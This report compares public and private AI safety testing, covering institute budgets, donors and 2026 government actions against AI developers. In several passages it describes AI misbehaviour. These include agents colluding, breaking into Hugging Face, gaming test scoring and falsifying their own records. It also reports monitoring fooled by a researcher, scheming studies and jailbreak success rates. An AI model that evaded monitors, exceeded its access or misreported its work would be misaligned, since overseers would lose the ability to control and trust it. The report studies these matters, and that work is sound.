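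Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. A White House official told The Information, the news website that first reported the October plan, that the change was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that are inconvenient for the technology industry. These fears are hard to test because public reports have halted, and the public might never know if CAISI found a serious problem and the White House ignored it.

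### Is the British budget six or eight times as large?

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

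Both ratios can be right. UK AISI's budget was £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year, and its parent department, DSIT, planned to give it £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.34 to the pound, these annual budgets are $88 million and $80 million. The table gives the ratio of each to CAISI's budget.

| UK AISI's annual budget | Compared with CAISI's $10 million | Compared with $15 million, including the loan |
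|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($88 million) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million ($80 million) | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer's figure includes the loan and fits the larger British budget, while the Associated Press's excludes the loan and fits the smaller budget. The loan accounts for most of the difference. The $10 million is a better guide to the funding CAISI can rely on, because the loan covers only two years.

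The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI will probably grow. Britain's October 2026 budget gave UK AISI an additional £120 million, although HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for it. If spread over three years and added to the planned £60 million a year, it would bring the annual budget to £100 million ($134 million), more than 13 times CAISI's $10 million. It would also reverse the cut from £66 million to £60 million, a level DSIT had described as enough to maintain current operations.

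Britain's technology companies had lobbied for the increase, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry body techUK, counts it as a success for techUK's own proposals. The same budget gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents in which AI agents have gone out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). But governments still rely on companies for some of what they need. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

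Testing requires money for more than salaries. Running an AI agent through a long hacking task hundreds of times uses a lot of compute, and studies of persuasion require thousands of paid participants. UK AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI computers as well as a larger budget. But the United States could easily match that $88 million budget, since it collects far more tax than Britain. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spend more than that on property and equipment in an hour.

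### Europe has the legal power

Unlike UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office is part of a body with legal powers over AI developers, the European Commission. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. From August 2026 the Commission could also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

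The Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff. This is similar in size to UK AISI's technical team, but the AI Office also has to write guidance, coordinate national regulators and promote the use of AI across 27 countries. Its staff therefore includes many lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only some of them could test a frontier model. Its legal power makes the office less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it still needs enough technical staff to know what to ask for and to understand the answers.

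| | People | Money | Access to models | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million in 2025–26 | Often before release, with the company's consent | None |
| CAISI | Slightly over 20 staff in 2025 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Often before release, with the company's consent | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, many of them not technical | Part of the Commission's budget | The law can compel it | Can lead to fines |

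UK AISI mainly lacks authority. CAISI is short of money, staff and political support, and the Commission has more power than its technical staff can easily use. These weaknesses differ too much for a general lack of talent to explain them.

### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

Members of both parties in Congress want to strengthen CAISI. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. According to Transformer, House rules capped the bill at $20 million.

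If a specialist cost the government $400,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and computing, the additional $10 million would pay for 25 people, about as many as CAISI had in 2025. If each cost $1.5 million, roughly the value of OpenAI's share awards alone, the same money would pay for six or seven. Congress can get much more testing for its money from people who accept a government salary, if enough of them want the job. They may be less willing to take it after seeing one director dismissed within days and another leave after three months.

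A permanent legal basis might help with that. No law currently guarantees CAISI's existence or sets its duties, so an administration can change its duties or close it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expects the bill would let CAISI continue much as it does now, but somewhat better. The bill would not require a developer to hand over a model or the president to act on the results.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license private bodies to audit the developers. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also limit states' power to regulate AI, which most Democrats oppose, so it has little chance of passing in full in this Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

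Some legislators would move CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying an unsafe product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with secret weapons research. But moving CAISI to a security agency could make the loss of public reporting permanent, and it would not protect its staff from the White House.

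Egan and colleagues want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation breaks down. They also want better legal protection for company employees who report dangers. They expect voluntary arrangements to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. A developer may be willing to let the government test a model when it expects only minor criticism, but much less willing if a bad result could delay a product worth billions.

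LawAI proposes a national reserve of AI specialists for emergencies. They would keep their ordinary jobs, and the government would vet them in advance, train them together and call them up when needed, as it does with military reservists. This would avoid months of hiring and clearance during a crisis and cost far less than employing them permanently. Because many of them would come from the companies whose models had caused the emergency, the government would have to decide beforehand which investigations they could join. Their employers might also be least willing to release them when the government needed them most.

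## Privately funded safety research compared with public

Private funding for AI safety work comes mainly from donors, who support independent institutes, and frontier developers, which employ their own safety teams. Several of the institutes test the same models as UK AISI and CAISI. A developer's staff can study a model while it is still in training, but outsiders usually have to ask for access.

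### Donors from 2000 to the FTX collapse

The oldest of the institutes, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI and later turned to making it safe. It relied on gifts from individuals. Peter Thiel gave more than $1 million over the years, and Jaan Tallinn was another early donor. Both also funded early efforts to build advanced AI by investing in DeepMind, whose founders had met Thiel through MIRI's annual conference.

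In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Nearly 300 teams applied for its first research grants, and 37 of them, mostly at universities, shared about $7 million.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon became the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and spent $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

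Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and hoped to give away up to $1 billion that year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. When FTX collapsed in November, AI safety lost one of its largest donors. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never got money they were counting on. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers.

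### What donors give now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, using public figures where they exist and estimates where they don't.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
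| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Giving would more than triple in a year if these expectations came true, but the 2026 figures are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Longview, which advises rich donors, has taken down the page where it said it aimed to direct $200 million. A few grants also appear twice because some funders give through others. For 2025, Coefficient reports a narrower figure of $351 million, which it committed to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field.

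Even the soft total is about 21 times UK AISI's budget. That money also pays for policy research, training courses, conferences and much other work that UK AISI does not do. The total is less than one day of the big technology companies' capital spending.

Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and safety researchers have no way to apply to it for funding. Manifund expects $250 million from it this year, about 0.2 per cent of what the foundation's OpenAI shares were worth after the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, and the company's stock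 market debut has made that wealth much easier to spend.

The institutes that could best use money made at AI companies may have to refuse it. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, has a similar rule. Wealthy Anthropic employees can therefore fund a great deal of safety research, but they cannot fund METR's inspection of Anthropic while they still work there.

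### Four institutes

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a fund run by the conference organiser TED), the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

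METR's most ambitious work so far is a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large operation from a company looking for it. As part of the study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, played the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's written reasoning.

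FAR.AI, founded in 2022, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and an industry-backed fund. In one study, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would refuse a direct request to promote mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it when told to do so. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds some of FAR.AI's work and so has a reason to praise it, but Google's changes to Gemini after the disclosure are better evidence of the work's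 value than a donor's opinion.

Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, studies scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people responsible for the model. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall. Apollo could design the tests itself, but it needed OpenAI to retrain the models.

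The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy more than models. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its named institutional funders are Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of its researchers, Luca Righetti, tried to estimate danger from the results of biology tests. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Reviewers reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain.

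These institutes are not evidence that private bodies can hire people whom governments can't afford. METR's best-paid employee in 2024 earned about $270,000, including pay from a related organisation, which is only slightly above the top federal rate for scarce specialists and far below what OpenAI pays. Like UK AISI, METR hires people who are willing to give up most of a company income, and it has run into the same limit. Barnes said in 2026 that METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite its new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Plenty of people want to enter the field, as GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025 show, but few of them have the experience to lead a test of a frontier model.

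Private institutes can hire faster than public ones because they can make an offer without a civil service competition or months of security clearance. GovAI's training programmes also supply UK AISI with staff.

### Safety teams inside the companies

Developers rarely publish what their safety teams cost or how many people work in them, so outsiders can't compare the companies' total with the donors'. The teams are free to change their company's models, a freedom that donors can't easily buy.

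"Constitutional Classifiers", a 2025 study by Anthropic, tested filters that read a user's request and the model's answer and block dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. In a test of 10,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also made the model refuse about 0.4 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests and use about 24 per cent more compute. A university might have invented the filters, but only Anthropic could decide to accept these drawbacks and put the filters into its products, which it did a few months later.

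A company can also withdraw its support for a safety team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new group, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years on controlling AI far more capable than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the group. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Competition between developers allowed him to continue similar work at Anthropic, but the OpenAI project lost its promised resources less than a year after it began.

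### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best example so far of a charity-funded institute acting as an accident investigator.

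Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They ultimately spent six days there and received about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data, equal to about 5 per cent of METR's total 2024 spending.

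The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, more than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own behaviour. About 7 per cent of the records were successfully falsified in some way, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

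OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed dates began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it read came from 7 to 13 July. The inquiry excluded the agents' subsequent break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced this behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were good enough. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased model that the investigators could not run, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

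The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up the other 5 per cent of the attackers. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of records, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

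OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version. METR says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

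Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about the result in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One objected that the team was much too small and the questions too narrow. Another thought that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that a limited outside inquiry was much better than the company's account alone.

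Both sides have a point. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and why, since the investigators read their reasoning and traced messages to the agents that wrote them, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI had been careless. The investigation also depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. If the company had not asked the team back for the second and third visits, METR would have had less than a quarter of the records.

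Anthropic offered METR better terms in October 2026, after several developers had pledged to give outside evaluators access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, except in a few categories such as customers' data and details of how it designs its models. METR may tell the public when Anthropic has removed something and whether METR agrees with the removal. Most evaluators get worse terms than these, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, which needs Anthropic's permission to publish its reviews.

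Six people are about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists. Assigning six each to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well would bring the total to 24, leaving almost nobody to develop new tests.

### Public and private testers side by side

The amounts in this table are not strictly comparable. The British and American figures are budgets, while METR's are spending from a past year and pledges that may cover several years.

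| | UK AISI | CAISI | METR | Developers' own teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | £66 million in 2025–26 | $10 million, plus a loan | $8.2 million spent in 2024; about $71 million pledged in six months of 2026 | Rarely published |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Slightly over 20 staff of all kinds in 2025 | 25, plus leaders | Rarely published |
| Unreleased models | Often, with consent | Often, with consent | Sometimes, with consent | Yes |
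| Classified knowledge | Through other agencies and vetted staff | Yes, under agreements of 2026 | None announced | Limited |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | None | None, but managers can act on findings |
| Independence from companies | No power to compel access | No power to compel access | Refuses their money, accepts free model use | None |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes some work, restricts the rest | Officials halted publication in June 2026 | Publishes, with some company redactions | Needs the employer's approval |
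| Stability of funding | Government plan for several years | No guarantee in law | Depends on donors renewing | Depends on the company's priorities |

UK AISI resembles METR more than it resembles CAISI. Neither METR nor UK AISI can force a company to do anything, and both rely on staff who could earn far more elsewhere. Governments still have a clear advantage in classified knowledge.

The table can't show which side does better research. A fair comparison would give a public team and a private team the same model, access and time, and count what each found. The known successes came from teams that differed in all of these. FAR.AI found a weakness in Gemini's handling of persuasion, and UK AISI found gaps in every leading model's safeguards, but neither result shows that the other institute would have missed it.

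Public bodies and privately funded groups also support each other's work. METR receives money from UK AISI and has a contract to advise the European AI Office. Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Apart Research, a non-profit, to test models for manipulation on behalf of the AI Office, which had a duty to enforce rules on this but lacked the capacity. Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to a British think tank, partly to build public support for UK AISI when it thought the institute's political backing was weakening.

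### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Coefficient accounted for 72 per cent of the giving Manifund lists for 2025 and would account for 54 per cent in 2026. These figures understate Moskovitz's influence, because he is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and gives to Lightcone Commons. Donors that appear separate can also share a source of money. For example, FAR.AI lists both Coefficient and CSET among its main supporters, and Coefficient's predecessor set up CSET. Epoch AI, which produces many of the best statistics on computing power, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

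Lily Kay's complaint about Rockefeller's officers and molecular biology therefore applies here. If a few grant-makers misjudge which dangers matter, much of the field may work on the wrong ones. Donors can also punish speech. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended to a researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. The company that runs the fund's grant rounds has said it doesn't want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

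Supporters of philanthropy can reply that a ministry is also a single funder, and that donors disagree. Tallinn's priorities include off-switches and speed limits for AI, while Schmidt Sciences spends more on making AI useful for science than on making it safe. This argument will be stronger if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders give as much as they have promised. For now, an institute that lost Coefficient's support would have trouble replacing it.

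### Donors who own part of the industry

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. A donor with such a stake might avoid paying for research that could delay a product or lead to strict regulation. This need not be a conscious decision, as grant-makers may find the industry's view of its own risks more reasonable than they otherwise would.

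Coefficient has tried to deal with this. It said in October 2026 that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) keeps a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The rule is sensible, but it does not cover shares that donors own personally.

METR's ban on company money leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't rule out money from a company's investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founding donor Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, has recommended grants to METR. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic. It found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly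 framed questions. One critical review can't prove that money has no influence, but a captured institute would avoid publishing this kind of review.

Companies have paid for some outside research more directly. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, raising a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first, which kept the companies at a distance from the grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that Meridian closed in 2025 and the companies' own association took over. Apollo and FAR.AI were among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. By November 2026, the fund had named no new recipients that year and seemed to be winding down.

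### Who can silence a tester?

A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it gave each of the four developers it studied a "silent exit option", and that its need for good relations with companies shaped that choice. This option makes companies more willing to take part, but it also lets those with the most to hide leave without bad publicity.

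Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says it is about to sign contracts with outside assessors. Whichever account is correct, news of the dismissals may well make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators.

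Governments can silence testers more completely than companies can. An order in June 2026 stopped CAISI's public assessments of every company at once, and its staff could not take their evaluations to another employer. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR could still publish what OpenAI had already agreed to, study released models, and keep its researchers at Anthropic.

Still, this argument counts against only one way of arranging public testing. Britain's institute kept publishing under three prime ministers, and a law could require testers to report and bar officials from suspending that requirement. A law could also give private evaluators a right of access, which donors can't buy for them.

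### "Fill gaps, not gulfs"

Whether donors could take over safety research if governments withdrew is a smaller version of a question American science recently faced. After the Trump administration cut or delayed many research grants in 2025, scientists turned to private foundations. Harvey Fineberg, the retired head of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, said that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) explains why.

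American universities and non-profit institutes spent nearly $115 billion on basic and applied research in 2023. Foundations and other non-profits gave $17 billion of that, or about 15 per cent. President Trump proposed cutting federal funding for such research by 37 per cent. If Washington pays for half of the research, the cut would have removed about $21 billion, more than foundations and other non-profits gave directly. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026. While the proposal was pending, foundations concentrated on people whose careers were most at risk. The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 young researchers, and the much smaller Research Corporation for Science Advancement provided $800,000 for 11 scientists.

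Foundation officials think their money is best spent on ideas too risky for a government agency, which can take over once there is some evidence that they work. Mark Raizen, a physicist in Texas who depends mostly on philanthropy, said the drawback is that foundations tend to move on once an idea has proved itself, while federal agencies renew grants for good work. Foundation funding is therefore much better suited to inventing a new test for AI models than to running the same test on every new model for twenty years.

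Private donors give AI safety many times what the British and American testing institutes receive, whereas in the rest of American science they add to a large public budget. Donors could immediately replace CAISI's $10 million, though not its access to secrets. Governments would find it much harder to replace the donors, since matching Coefficient's $1 billion would take more than eleven times UK AISI's yearly budget. Private funding can also end suddenly, as it did for the FTX Future Fund's grantees, who had almost no warning.

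## How governments have used their power over AI companies

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to withdraw a model. Other parts of a government sometimes can, using procurement and export laws written for other products. In 2026 the Trump administration used such laws twice against Anthropic, and OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request. In the same months, opponents of regulation got the president to cancel an order on AI testing on the day he was due to sign it.

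### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

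President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, and Hegseth announced that he was naming it a supply-chain risk. Governments normally use that label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage their systems. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later his department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

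Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Judge suspended the label on 26 March | Judges left the label in place in April |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
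| Main ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the Pentagon, on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote in March that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Despite the August ruling, undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk at the Pentagon and throughout the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

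The Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and where the law was ambiguous they favoured the government because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence they accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. But Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that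 Anthropic trained the model and could send updates. That part of the reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since they all train their models.

Seventeen former senior national-security officials, from administrations of both parties, asked the court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the label four days before he signed the determination meant to justify it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The government urged them on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

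Few people dispute that the Pentagon could have let the contract end over terms it disliked. The label went further because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth still did not get what he had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The Pentagon also lost easy access to a supplier whose Mythos model it still wanted.

### An order cancelled on the day

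Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 worried officials because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an executive order under which developers could give security agencies access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was to sign it on 21 May in front of executives from five companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying in. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

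Reports agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, called the president that morning. Sacks feared that a voluntary review might become compulsory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* and the Washington Post also credit Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg with persuading the White House. Musk denied this, saying the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). There is therefore good evidence that Sacks changed the president's mind, but the part Musk and Zuckerberg played is uncertain.

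The industry was not united, either. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary reviews. Some of Trump's allies wanted mandatory testing, which Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to adopt a few days earlier.

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The revision cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had pushed for 14) and gave the commerce secretary a part in the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered". Under one clause, nothing in the order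 authorises mandatory licensing.

The cancelled draft had contained the same clause, so the opponents mainly gained time, which matters to a developer in a race. The length of the window might also have mattered to the testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so a 90-day window could have left the government with six to examine at once. Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

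### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an agreed process, the government would improvise when a threat appeared and would probably overreach. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5 or the closely related Fable 5, which was on general release. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

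Another company, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies as Amazon, had told officials that it could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power. Axios reported that officials had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. The company wrote that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Transformer found no formal test or agreed threshold behind the decision, and CAISI had little influence on it.

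The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated online access to a model as an export. Three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggested that such access was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control it. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from every country. A Biden administration rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the official control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review.

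None of this helped Anthropic's customers. One of them, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, but a lawsuit normally takes far longer than the controls lasted. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fox Business could not establish why officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

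### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. It showed them to the government first and, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media. The company also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

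Officials did not use any legal power in this case. They didn't need to, because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best models. The delay lasted only about 12 days, and OpenAI could still earn money from its older models. A company facing a six-month delay might have gone to court.

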